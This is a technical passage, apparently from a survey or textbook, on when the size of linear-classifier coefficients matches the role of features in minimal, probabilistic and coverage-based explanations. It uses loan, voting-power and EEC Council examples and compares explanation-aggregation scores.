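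The researcher has to choose those ranges. For elevation, Grace and Bollen used the observed range, 60 to 1,225 metres, because they did not want to assume that the relationship held outside it. For cover, they set the upper limit at 270%, a value from later years of the study. Cover can exceed 100% because plants overlap. They say their comparisons are valid only within these ranges.

### Same coefficients, different ranges

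Minimal explanations depend on the choice of range in the same way. In the two-feature classifier of Rocha Filho and colleagues, which has coefficients of −0.8 and 2, the first feature alone explained the decision when both ranges ran from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.608. The table keeps the input and the classifier and changes only the ranges:

| Range of first feature | Range of second feature | Loss, first | Loss, second | Minimal explanations |
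|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.758 | 0.6 | First feature alone |
| 0 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | 0.758 | 0.8 | Both together |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 0.598 | 0.6 | Either alone |
| 0 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1 | 0.598 | 0.8 | Second feature alone |

Two small changes to the ranges are enough to produce every possible answer except an empty explanation. The first change could be much smaller, because the second feature becomes necessary as soon as its range extends to −0.004.

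Widening a range can only raise losses, so it can make a sufficient set insufficient but never the reverse. Narrowing one feature's range can bring a different feature into an explanation. In the third row, narrowing the first feature's range makes the second feature sufficient by itself.

Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give an example in which a constraint changes the minimal explanations. Their classifier, which is not linear, accepts anyone with exactly one spouse and men with none. If the number of spouses can be anything, the only minimal explanation for accepting a man with one spouse is that he has one spouse. If the law allows at most one spouse, "male" becomes a second minimal explanation, because every man is then accepted. This matters for fairness because Cooper and Bousdira judge it by whether explanations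 contain protected features such as sex.

Sometimes the range has an obvious source, such as a legal limit, a physical limit or the values a form accepts. If it is instead taken from the lowest and highest values in the data, a single record can change other people's explanations. Suppose the bank does this, and its data includes one overdrawn customer with savings of −1. For the original applicant, whose savings are 0.5, the loss for savings rises from 2 to 4 × 1.5 = 6. This exceeds the gap of 4.5, so every minimal explanation must now include savings. Income with time in job no longer guarantees the approval, and neither does income with debt. The two explanations that already contained savings remain valid.

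Rescaling doesn't remove the problem. If the bank rescaled the new range to run from 0 to 1, savings would get a coefficient of 8, the largest of any feature, because of one customer. The applicant's value would become 0.75 and the loss would still be 6.

The bank could ignore extreme records, for example by cutting off the top and bottom 1% of values. The explanations would then be the same length or shorter, but they would not be guaranteed to hold for applicants outside the cut. No choice of ranges is neutral, so an explanation should come with the ranges used to compute it.

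### Features that cannot vary independently

Everything so far has assumed that the free features can all take their worst values at once, but often they can't. Suppose no lender allows anyone's debt to exceed their income, measured on the bank's scales. The original applicant, with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.5, satisfies this rule. The rule excludes the worst case for the bank's score, which was an income of 0 with a debt of 1.

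The losses then stop adding up:

| Free features | Lowest-scoring possible values | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Debt | Debt 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Income and debt | Both 0 | 5 | 3 |

If debt stays at 0.5, income can only fall to 0.5. If both are free, they can fall to 0 together, for a loss of 3 points. That is less than the 5 points lost in the independent case, but more than the 2.1 points that the two separate losses under the rule add up to, so a single loss per feature is no longer enough to tell which sets are sufficient.

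Under the rule, any two of the four features form a minimal explanation of the approval. Three of the six pairs leave out income. Without the rule, an explanation that left out income needed all three other features. For example, savings and debt are now sufficient together, partly because a debt of 0.5 implies an income of at least 0.5.

In an example from Cooper and Bousdira, a training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. A linear classifier for this rule could give maternity leave an arbitrarily large coefficient. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so "not employed" guarantees admission by itself, and a minimal explanation omits maternity leave.

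Dependence can also make the coefficients arbitrary. Software often stores a categorical feature as several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". The bank's housing question, which gives 1.5 points to owners, 0.5 to tenants and 0 to people living with their parents, would become three columns. Adding 10 to all three coefficients and subtracting 10 from the constant changes no real applicant's score, since everyone has exactly one "yes". The coefficients are now 11.5, 10.5 and 10, all much larger than the one for income. A program that respects the constraint still calculates that an owner can lose at most 1.5 points, but one that ignores it gets 11.5, because it compares the owner with someone who has no housing status.

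### Explanations under constraints

The simplest remedy is to keep the definition of a minimal explanation but check only inputs that can occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, credit this version to earlier work. They prove that every ordinary minimal explanation contains one that is minimal under this version, so accounting for constraints can shorten explanations. They also show that accounting for constraints can add strange explanations.

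In one of their cases, a classifier approves a drug for everyone who is not pregnant, and its coefficient for sex is zero. For a male patient, "not pregnant" is a minimal explanation of the approval. So is "male", since men cannot be pregnant. Without such constraints between features, a feature with a coefficient of zero never appears in a minimal explanation.

A constraint between features can produce many minimal explanations made up entirely of features with a coefficient of zero. In another case, the classifier uses only the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature "yes" exactly when about half or more of the others are. With 21 features, all "yes", any 10 of the first 20 guarantee the decision. That gives 184,756 minimal explanations containing only zero-coefficient features, and one consisting of the last feature alone.

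Cooper and Amgoud discard the superfluous ones by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, while "male" covers only men, so "male" goes. They define three kinds of explanation on this basis:

- A *coverage-based* explanation is a sufficient set whose coverage does not lie strictly inside that of another sufficient set.
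- A *minimal* coverage-based explanation is one from which no feature can be removed without losing that property.
- *Preferred* explanations keep only one of several minimal ones that have identical coverage.

In the case with 21 features, only the explanation with the last feature remains. But preferred explanations can still omit a feature with a large coefficient. "Owner: yes" covers exactly the same applicants as "tenant: no" combined with "living with parents: no". Only one of the two is kept, and the definition doesn't specify which, so the column with the coefficient of 11.5 may be dropped.

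Accounting for dependence between features takes more computing time. The time remains manageable for the basic deletion procedure when the classifier is linear and the constraints are too, such as debt not exceeding income. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes this procedure for linear support vector machines. It solves one linear programme per feature, which takes polynomial time. However, the proof for the quick method of fixing the features with the largest losses first no longer applies, because it relies on the losses being additive.

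Cooper and Amgoud prove that, for classifiers and constraints in general, testing whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is complete for a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than checking sufficiency. Finding a coverage-based explanation can take one such test per feature. This is the worst case over all classifiers, and linear ones may be easier.

Cooper and Amgoud also offer a faster method that checks only the rows of a dataset. These rows already satisfy any real-world constraints, and the method works even if nobody can inspect the classifier. For m rows and n features, finding an irreducible explanation takes time proportional to m × n², while finding a coverage-based one takes time proportional to m² × n². With 10,000 rows and 20 features, that is about 4 million steps for an irreducible explanation and 40 billion for a coverage-based one.

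But a dataset also lacks many possible inputs, and explanations drawn from it can contradict one another. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a classifier might label a mouse a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". Both explanations hold in a dataset without a platypus, but they contradict each other when applied to a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

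## When coefficient size does give the right order

In the counterexamples so far, coefficient size gave the wrong order because a feature had little room to move in the harmful direction, the features' ranges had different widths, or one feature limited another. The last two causes are absent when all features are yes/no and can take any combination of values.

### Yes/no features

If "yes" and "no" are coded as 1 and 0, every range has a width of 1. A feature's current value either supports the decision or opposes it. For an approval, a "yes" supports the decision if the coefficient is positive, and a "no" supports it if the coefficient is negative. A supporting feature's loss is the absolute value of its coefficient, and an opposing feature's loss is zero.

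Sorting the supporting features by loss therefore gives the same order as sorting them by absolute coefficient. Barceló and colleagues define a feature's importance for an approval as its coefficient if its value is 1 and minus its coefficient if its value is 0, so importance is positive for supporting features and negative for opposing ones.

The largest-loss-first algorithm therefore takes the supporting features with the largest coefficients first. An exchange argument also shows that no other choice needs fewer features. Suppose a sufficient set contains feature i and leaves out feature j, whose loss is at least as large. Swapping the two changes the total loss of the free features by L_i − L_j, which is zero or negative, so the set stays sufficient.

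Repeated swaps turn any sufficient set of k features into the k most important ones. So, as Barceló and colleagues prove, checking that one set is enough to find out whether any set of k features can guarantee a decision. With 100 features and k = 5, this means checking one set instead of more than 75 million.

They show that the same order also gives the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. To test whether k changes are enough, one only has to flip the k most important supporting features and see whether the class changes.

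Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, work through a classifier with five yes/no features. It accepts an input if the weighted sum is at least 5, and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a sum of 6:

| Feature | Coefficient | Present value | Importance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
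| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The gap is 1, and a sum of exactly 5 still counts as acceptance, so the losses of the free features can total at most 1. The first, third and fourth features each have a loss greater than 1, so together they form the only minimal explanation. They also have the three largest absolute coefficients.

### Explanations that hold with high probability

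A minimal explanation must guarantee the decision for every combination of values of the other features, including very unlikely ones. A probabilistic explanation only requires the decision to hold with probability at least p when the other features take random values. Subercaseaux and colleagues study the case in which each of those features is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Fixing the features of the example in order of importance gives these probabilities of acceptance:

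| Fixed features | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| First | 1/2 |
| First and third | 7/8 |
| First, third and fourth | 1 |

With the first and third features fixed, the sum is 5 + second + 2 × fourth − fifth. It falls below 5 only if the second and fourth are 0 and the fifth is 1, which is one of eight equally likely cases, so this pair reaches 7/8. No other pair does as well. The first and fourth reach 5/8, the third and fourth reach 1/2, and the second and fifth reach only 1/8.

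Fixing the first and second features gives a probability of 3/8, which is less than the 1/2 from fixing the first alone. The second feature's current value counts against the decision, so fixing it prevents it from taking a more favorable value. Adding a feature to an ordinary sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but adding one to a probabilistic explanation can make it insufficient.

Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for every k, fixing the k most important features gives the highest probability possible with k features. The argument again swaps one feature for another. Suppose two otherwise identical explanations differ in that the first fixes feature i and leaves j free, while the second fixes j and leaves i free, and i is more important than j. In both cases a fair coin decides whether the free feature keeps its present value. If the value changes, the gap shrinks by j's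 importance in the first case and by i's in the second. If both cases use the same coin, the first explanation never ends up with the lower score.

A more extreme example has one coefficient of 1,000, 999 coefficients of 1 and a threshold of 1,250. If all the features are 1, the sum is 1,999 and the gap is 749. Changing the large feature alone could overturn the decision, so every explanation needs it. At most 749 of the small features may be free, so a minimal explanation must also fix 250 of them, for a total of 251 features.

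With only the large feature fixed, the classifier still accepts the input if at least 250 of the 999 others are 1. On average about 500 are, and 250 is nearly 16 standard deviations below that, so the probability of acceptance is above 0.999999. Fixing the large feature therefore leads to acceptance for practically every input, although it does not guarantee it, provided that inputs really behave like fair coins.

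The size of an explanation can depend heavily on the required probability p. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any p below 1 and any increase in p, however small, the increase multiplies the number of features needed for some linear classifiers. The factor can grow almost as fast as the square root of the total number of features.

Coefficient size gives the order in which to add features here, but finding how many to add is harder. Computing the exact probability for a given set is as hard as counting the solutions of a knapsack problem. About 18,400 random samples are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. The estimate can still fall on the wrong side of p when the true probability is very close to p. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore pick a random target near p, which is unlikely to be that close to the true probability,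 and use binary search to find the stopping point. Even so, they call the method computationally expensive for 500 features at fairly ordinary settings.

### When some values are more likely than others

The swap argument needs the two features to be equally likely to flip. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for having a bank account, 2 for owning a home and 2 for a permanent job, and approves at 5 points or more. An applicant with all three has 7 points. The probability of approval with one feature fixed depends on how common bank accounts are:

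| Fixed feature | If half of all people have an account | If 99% have an account |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | 75% | 75% |
| Home | 50% | 99% |

Home ownership and permanent jobs each have a probability of one half throughout. When nearly everyone has an account, fixing that feature adds little because it was already unlikely to change. At p = 0.9, owning a home is a complete probabilistic explanation and having an account isn't, although the account has the larger coefficient. When the explanation must guarantee the prediction with certainty, it doesn't matter how common accounts are. The account's loss of 3 exceeds the gap of 2, so every minimal explanation includes the account.

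Subercaseaux and colleagues state that their result also holds if all features have the same probability of being 1, but the swap requires all features to be equally likely to keep their present values. For example, with coefficients of 3 and −2 and a threshold of 2, the input (1, 0) scores 3. If each feature is 1 with probability 0.99, fixing the first preserves the decision with probability only 0.01, because the second will almost certainly become 1. Fixing the second preserves it with probability 0.99. If each feature is 1 with probability 0.5, the condition holds for every input.

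Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists for finding a smallest probabilistic explanation when features have different probabilities. But they prove that, for linear classifiers with independent features, checking features one at a time is enough to establish that an explanation is irreducible, whatever the features' probabilities. If no single feature can be removed without taking the probability below p, then no group of features can be either. An irreducible explanation may still be larger than the smallest one.

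The coefficients do not determine these probabilities. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) prove in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* that infinitely many naive Bayes models, each with its own distribution of the features, give exactly the same predictions as one logistic regression. In their example, two such models share the coefficients 2.23 and −0.20, but the second feature is 1 for about 48% of inputs in one model and 91% in the other. A probabilistic explanation therefore requires information about the population as well as the classifier.

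### Influence over all inputs

The results so far concern single decisions. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, measure a feature's influence over all inputs. For a linear classifier, their measure amounts to how often the class changes when a random input gets a new random value for that feature.

They derive the measure from three conditions:

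- A feature that never affects the class has zero influence.
- Relabelling the features or their values makes no difference.
- When two separate batches of inputs from one class are combined, with the inputs from the other class unchanged, the influences add up.

Only one measure of influence in a dataset satisfies all three, apart from a constant factor. If every feature is yes/no and the dataset contains every combination of values, this measure is the same as the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a voter's choice decides the outcome of a weighted vote.

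Their main result on linear classifiers is that ranking features by influence gives the same order as ranking them by absolute coefficient, provided the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and no coefficient is zero. The only exceptions are ties, for instance when a classifier puts every input in the same class, so no feature has any influence.

For positive coefficients, the proof is another exchange argument. Suppose the class changes when the feature with the smaller coefficient takes some new value. Then either giving the other feature that value would also change the class, or rearranging the values involved produces a matching case in which only the feature with the larger coefficient changes the class. The two cases are equally likely because all the features have the same uniform distribution.

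The theorem applies to Rocha Filho and colleagues' two-feature classifier, whose coefficients are −0.8 and 2. Redrawing the second feature changes the class for 26% of random inputs, and redrawing the first changes it for 13%. The feature with the larger coefficient is therefore twice as influential over the whole square, even though the other feature alone explains the decision in the narrow strip.

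Influence is not proportional to coefficient size, and increasing a feature's coefficient can even reduce its influence. Datta and colleagues show this with a single feature and a classifier that accepts when the coefficient times the feature is at least 1. With a coefficient of 2, the classifier accepts values from 0.5 upwards, and redrawing the feature changes the class half the time. With a coefficient of 10, it accepts values from 0.1 upwards. Most values are then on the same side of the cutoff, so the class changes only 18% of the time. The theorem ranks features within one classifier and does not compare the same feature across two.

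Real features rarely have identical uniform distributions. In the lender example, if the three features are independent and each holds for half of people, redrawing the bank account changes the decision in 37.5% of cases and redrawing home ownership changes it in 12.5%. If 99% of people have an account instead, the figures become 1.5% and about 25%, which reverses the order.

Datta and colleagues also define a weighted measure, in which common inputs count for more but every alternative value of the feature counts equally. The bank account still ranks first by that measure, because switching it would change the decision for 75% of people, compared with 49.5% for home ownership. The weighted measure describes what would happen if people gained or lost an account, while the redrawing measure describes how much existing differences between people affect the decisions made about them. An auditor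 who uses the word "influence" should specify which measure they mean.

### Coefficient times value

Text classifiers often use a feature for each word, equal to the number of times the word occurs multiplied by its inverse document frequency. This second factor is larger for rare words. With N documents in the collection, N_j of which contain the word, a common version is

log((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1

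*A Sea of Words* (2022) analyses how Anchors, an explanation method, behaves on such classifiers. Anchors searches for a short list of words that preserves the prediction with high probability while the other words vary at random. For a linear classifier, an idealised version adds words in order of coefficient times inverse document frequency, highest first, until the probability is high enough. It never adds a word that counts against the prediction. The proof relies on an approximation for long documents and covers only lists shorter than half the document.

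*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) finds the same order for the reverse task. Its method, FRED, looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the prediction by a chosen amount. On a linear classifier, FRED also starts with the words that have the highest product of coefficient and inverse document frequency, and it leaves out words with negative coefficients.

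This order can differ from the coefficient order. Suppose that, in a collection of 999 restaurant reviews, "great" has a coefficient of 1.5 and appears in 499 reviews, while "impeccable" has a coefficient of 0.8 and appears in 9. Their inverse document frequencies are 1.69 and 5.61. "Impeccable" therefore comes first, because one occurrence of it adds 4.5 to the score and one occurrence of "great" adds 2.5.

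These results agree with the omission rule when the only allowed change is deleting words, which moves a word's feature from its present value down to 0. Over that range, a word with a positive coefficient has a loss equal to its coefficient times its value, and a word with a negative coefficient has no loss. If new words could also be added, a hostile editor could add "terrible" any number of times, and the losses would be very different.

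Coefficient times value is therefore the right quantity when the alternative to the present value is 0. A different alternative gives a different order. Khosravi and colleagues note that, if the features are independent, an unknown feature contributes its coefficient times its mean to the expected score. Learning its value then changes the expected score by the coefficient times the value's distance from the mean. The table compares the alternatives for the original loan applicant, assuming average values of 0.75 for income, 0.2 for savings, 0.5 for time in job and 0.4 for debt:

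| Feature | Coefficient | Compared with the worst value (the loss) | Compared with 0 | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Savings | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Time in job | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | −2 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

Income ranks first when this applicant is compared with someone who has no income, but a distant third when the comparison is with an average applicant, because this applicant's income is close to average.

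### What an omitted feature can still do

A fair argument for coefficients is that a feature left out of a minimal explanation can still be relevant. One minimal explanation of the loan approval contains savings, time in job and debt. With those three fixed, the score can still vary from 0.5 to 5.5 depending on income. The bank approves the loan in every case, but if it also uses the score to set the interest rate, income will matter a great deal to the applicant.

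Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, address part of this objection by searching for minimal explanations that keep the classifier's confidence above a chosen level. To calculate that confidence, they find the score closest to the threshold among all inputs that an explanation covers, and convert it to a confidence level. The deletion procedure stays the same, except that it removes a feature only if the confidence would remain above the chosen level.

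If a linear classifier's score must stay at or above some level t instead of 0, the gap shrinks from g to g − t, and the losses of the free features may add up to at most that amount. If the bank's classifier is a logistic regression, it turns a score s into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so the original applicant's score of 4.5 corresponds to 98.9%.

| Confidence to guarantee | Lowest score allowed | Loss allowed for free features | Minimal explanations |
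|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the decision alone) | 0 | 4.5 | Income with any one other feature; savings, time in job and debt |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.11 | Income with savings; income with time in job |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.56 | Income, savings and time in job |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.61 | All four features |

The explanation without income guarantees only 62% confidence. If more is required, every explanation includes income, the feature with the largest coefficient. Losses still determine the order, however, and a feature that already has its worst value is left out whatever confidence is required.

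Chagas and colleagues tested the idea on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, using 100 inputs from each class in four datasets. Ordinary minimal explanations often guaranteed little more than 50% confidence, even when the classifier was confident about the input itself. These are the averages for the positive class in two of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Confidence in the input | Ordinary explanation | Explanation keeping 75% of the score |
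|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14 | 87% | 4.9 features, 58% guaranteed | 6.7 features, 84% guaranteed |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 92% | 13.3 features, 52% guaranteed | 19.1 features, 89% guaranteed |

For 1% to 34% of the inputs, depending on the dataset and class, the search found an explanation of the same size with a higher guaranteed confidence. A stronger explanation may also leave out features from the old one. For one person in the income data, the new explanation dropped occupation and age, added three other features and raised the guarantee from 51% to 89%. These figures come from tree models and may not carry over, though the calculation is much easier for linear classifiers.

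A confidence guarantee still doesn't show how much each feature contributes or in which direction. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a set of features as a "binary mask", since each feature is either in or out. They propose sparse linear explanations, which assign weights to at most k features. The weighted sum must equal the model's prediction for the input.

In their example, a bank offers a customer an interest rate of 8%. In the explanation, a low ratio of debt to income contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. A plain set of these two features would not show that the first lowers the rate and the second raises it, which the customer would need to know to negotiate a better rate.

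An explanation of this kind covers every input whose selected features have the same weighted sum, so a change in one selected feature can cancel a change in another. Koriche and colleagues measure the explanation's error by how much the model's predictions vary among those inputs, under a distribution that can concentrate on inputs close to the one being explained. In their experiments, these explanations had lower errors than those of LIME and MAPLE, two established methods that also fit simple linear models to a complex one.

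The method works on yes/no features and treats the model as a black box, so the numbers it produces are not the model's coefficients, even if the model is linear. Keeping only the k largest contributions would usually give the wrong total, so the numbers for the selected features also have to account for what the omitted ones contributed. A number in a sparse explanation can therefore be larger or smaller than the feature's own contribution to the score.

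## What counting all minimal explanations shows

The original loan applicant has four minimal explanations, but software normally returns only one. An applicant who sees only "savings, time in job and debt" might conclude that income played no part in the approval, although the other three explanations all contain it. Listing every minimal explanation avoids this mistake and makes it possible to compare a feature's coefficient with its role in the decision.

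### Many explanations of one decision

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that uses rules instead of coefficients. A lender accepts anyone over 20 who wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who wants to pay for a course qualifies on all three grounds if they have a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. The minimal explanations are age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Someone who receives only the first explanation cannot tell whether the credit score mattered, even though the score is arguably more relevant than age because it is enough by itself.

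A single decision can have millions of minimal explanations. Suppose a classifier has 30 yes/no features, each with a coefficient of 1, and accepts an input if the sum is at least 15. If all 30 features are "yes", every choice of 15 features is a minimal explanation, so there are 155,117,520 of them. Each one leaves out 15 features that matter exactly as much as the 15 it contains. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that with n features the number can grow in proportion to 2^n / √n.

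Trained classifiers can have very many explanations too. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets with up to 32 features and listed the minimal explanations of 94,174 decisions, stopping at a million per decision. The number of explanations per decision ranged from one to the limit and averaged about 29,200, though the average would probably have been higher without the limit.

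Their listing method extends the rule of fixing the features with the largest losses first. For the loan applicant, whose losses are 4, 2, 2 and 1, the fixed features must account for more than 4.5:

1. Fix income and savings, which account for 6. This is the first explanation.
2. Free savings and fix time in job instead. The total is again 6, which gives the second.
3. Free time in job and fix debt. The total is 5, which gives the third.
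4. Free income and start again from savings. Savings, time in job and debt account for 5, which gives the fourth.
5. Without income, freeing any other feature leaves at most 4, so the search ends.

Every set found this way is minimal. The method adds features in decreasing order of loss until the total passes the required amount. Removing the last feature brings the total back below that amount, and so does removing any earlier one, because its loss is at least as large. The method also abandons a branch as soon as the remaining features could not reach the required total, so it never searches for long without finding an explanation. It took at most 12 seconds to list a million explanations.

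### Unequal coefficients, equal roles

The lender in the earlier example gives 3 points for a bank account, 2 for owning a home and 2 for a permanent job. When it approved applicants at 5 points, every minimal explanation of an approval included the account. If it lowers the threshold to 4, any two of the three are enough and no single one is. A lender that gave 1 point for each and approved at 2 would make the same decision about every applicant.

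On yes/no features, coefficients of (3, 2, 2) with a threshold of 4 define the same classifier as coefficients of (1, 1, 1) with a threshold of 2. Anything that depends only on the decisions is therefore the same for both, including the minimal explanations, the probabilistic explanations and each feature's influence over a population. The account's extra point has a large effect at a threshold of 5 but none at 4.

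The coefficients can differ much more than this. With coefficients of 99, 99 and 1 and a threshold of 100, any two features are again enough and no single feature is. The feature with a coefficient of 1 has the same role as the other two.

The extra points still affect the score. At the lower threshold, an applicant with an account and a home has 5 points, while one with a home and a job has 4. The two classifiers can give different results if features can take values between 0 and 1. An input of (1, 0.4, 0.4) scores 4.6 with the first set of coefficients, which is enough, and 1.8 with the second, which is not.

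A difference between two positive coefficients may mean nothing, but the coefficients are never in the wrong order when one feature is enough to reach the threshold in a case where the other is not. Suppose that, for some choice of the other features, having an account is enough to reach the threshold but owning a home is not. Then the account must have the larger coefficient in every version of the classifier that uses the same yes/no coding.

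Similarly, a larger worst-case loss doesn't always give a feature a larger role in explaining a single decision. In the original loan example, income with any one other feature guarantees the approval, and so do the other three together. Savings, time in job and debt are therefore interchangeable, even though savings has twice the loss and twice the absolute coefficient of debt. Losses of 2 for income and 1 for each other feature, with 3 as the amount to reach, would give the same four explanations.

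### Features as voters

In a weighted vote, each member has a certain number of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. A linear classifier with yes/no features and positive coefficients can be described this way for an input in which every feature is 1, with the features as members, their coefficients as votes and the threshold as the quota. A fixed feature keeps contributing its coefficient, while a free one may fall to 0, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when its coefficients add up to at least the threshold. A sufficient set is therefore a winning coalition, and a minimal explanation is a minimal winning coalition, one that loses if any member leaves. The comparison also holds for other inputs if each feature's votes are the most that freeing it can lower the score.

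Voting theorists have long distinguished votes from power. Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, calls it a widely shared hypothesis that the distribution of votes is a poor guide to voting power. People therefore use power indices, which assign each member a number for its power. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, trace this work to at least the mid-1940s.

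A standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. Decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. There are four minimal winning coalitions:

- Germany, France and Italy
- Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium
- Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium
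- France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium

Luxembourg is in none of them. Its vote could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes. A yes/no feature in Luxembourg's position would have a positive coefficient but no effect on any decision.

Each member with 4 or 2 votes is in three of the four coalitions. By this count Belgium is as powerful as Germany, but it cannot always replace Germany. A coalition of Belgium, France and Italy would have only 10 votes and would lose.

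*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Luxembourg was powerless only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. Other decisions by weighted vote also needed the support of at least four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had enough votes together but were only three states, so Luxembourg could be the fourth. This double rule has the same winning coalitions as a single weighted vote with weights of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 10. Luxembourg's weight in that single vote is 1, the same as in votes on Commission proposals, where it had no power.

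The same article considers what would have happened if the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg had first voted among themselves and then acted as a bloc. With their Council votes of 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 3, any two of them could decide, just as if each had one vote and the quota were 2. Luxembourg would then have had as much power as Belgium, whereas without the bloc it had none.

### Three scores

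Showing people every minimal explanation is rarely practical. Biradar and colleagues instead combine all the explanations of a decision into one number per feature, and they propose three ways to do it:

- The *Holler-Packel score* is the number of minimal explanations that contain the feature.
- The *Deegan-Packel score* also counts these explanations, but each one counts as 1 divided by its size. Being in a two-feature explanation adds 1/2, and being in a four-feature explanation adds 1/4.
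- The *responsibility score* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal explanation that contains the feature.

A feature that is in no minimal explanation gets 0 on all three. The first two are named after voting indices and the third after a measure of causal strength.

Holler's "notorious example" shows how far the first two can depart from the coefficients. The weights are 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and the threshold is 51. Read as a classifier with all five features at 1, it has five minimal explanations. One consists of the 35 and the 20. Three consist of the 35 and two of the 15s. The last consists of the 20 and all three 15s. The scores for this case and for the Council are:

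| Case | Coefficient | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 4 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Council | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Council | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five features | 35 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Five features | 20 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Five features | 15 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The feature with a coefficient of 20 appears in two explanations, and each feature with a coefficient of 15 appears in three. The first two scores therefore rank the feature with a coefficient of 20 last.

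This happens because minimal explanations leave out three sets in which the 20 is essential. Each consists of the 35, the 20 and one of the 15s. Removing the 20 lowers the total to 50, one short of the threshold, but removing the 15 leaves the set sufficient. The set is therefore not minimal, and neither score counts it. The Banzhaf index counts every sufficient set in which a feature is essential, even if other features in the set are not. That gives 11 for the 35, 5 for the 20 and 3 for each 15, which agrees with the order of the coefficients.

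The reversal also affects an earlier use of the first score. Marques-Silva and colleagues used the features that occur most often in minimal explanations to judge two other methods, Anchors and SHAP. On two datasets both methods mostly picked frequent features, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchors picked none of the most frequent ones. The researchers suggest that Anchors' explanations in those cases may rely on less influential features and be less trustworthy. They may be right, but a feature can also be rare in minimal explanations because it is strong enough to make others unnecessary.

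### Why responsibility follows the losses

The responsibility score cannot rank a feature below one with a smaller loss. When every feature equals 1 and every coefficient is positive, it therefore cannot rank a feature below one with a smaller coefficient. The proof uses the same kind of swap as the earlier exchange arguments.

Suppose feature i's loss is at least as large as feature j's, and take the smallest minimal explanation that contains j. If it also contains i, then i's score is at least as high as j's. If it does not, replacing j with i gives a set of the same size that is still sufficient. This set may contain superfluous features, but i is not one of them, because the old explanation without j was not sufficient. Removing the superfluous features leaves a minimal explanation that contains i and is no larger than the original, so i's score is again at least as high as j's.

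*Local Monotonicity of Power* (2004) attributes the corresponding idea in voting to Isbell. In 1958 Isbell called one voter "at least as desirable as" another if the first can make a coalition win whenever the second can.

The responsibility score avoids reversals but produces many ties. In the five-feature case it gives 0.5 to both the 35 and the 20, although the 35 is in twice as many explanations. In the loan example it gives 0.5 to all four features, since each belongs to a two-feature explanation. The Holler-Packel score does separate income, which is in three explanations, from the others, which are in two each.

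An experiment by Biradar and colleagues illustrates both the usefulness of the scores and the ties. They used classifiers designed to conceal bias. Such a classifier decides almost every real case by a sensitive feature such as race, but switches to harmless features when an input looks artificial, as the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate often do. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, the scores ranked race first far more often than the methods under attack did:

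| Attack aimed at | Attacked method | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 94.6% |

In the attack on LIME, however, the responsibility score also ranked each of two harmless features first in 60% of cases, often tied with race. The experiment shows that counting explanations can find a dominant feature that other methods miss, but it doesn't test whether the scores follow coefficients, because these classifiers are not linear.

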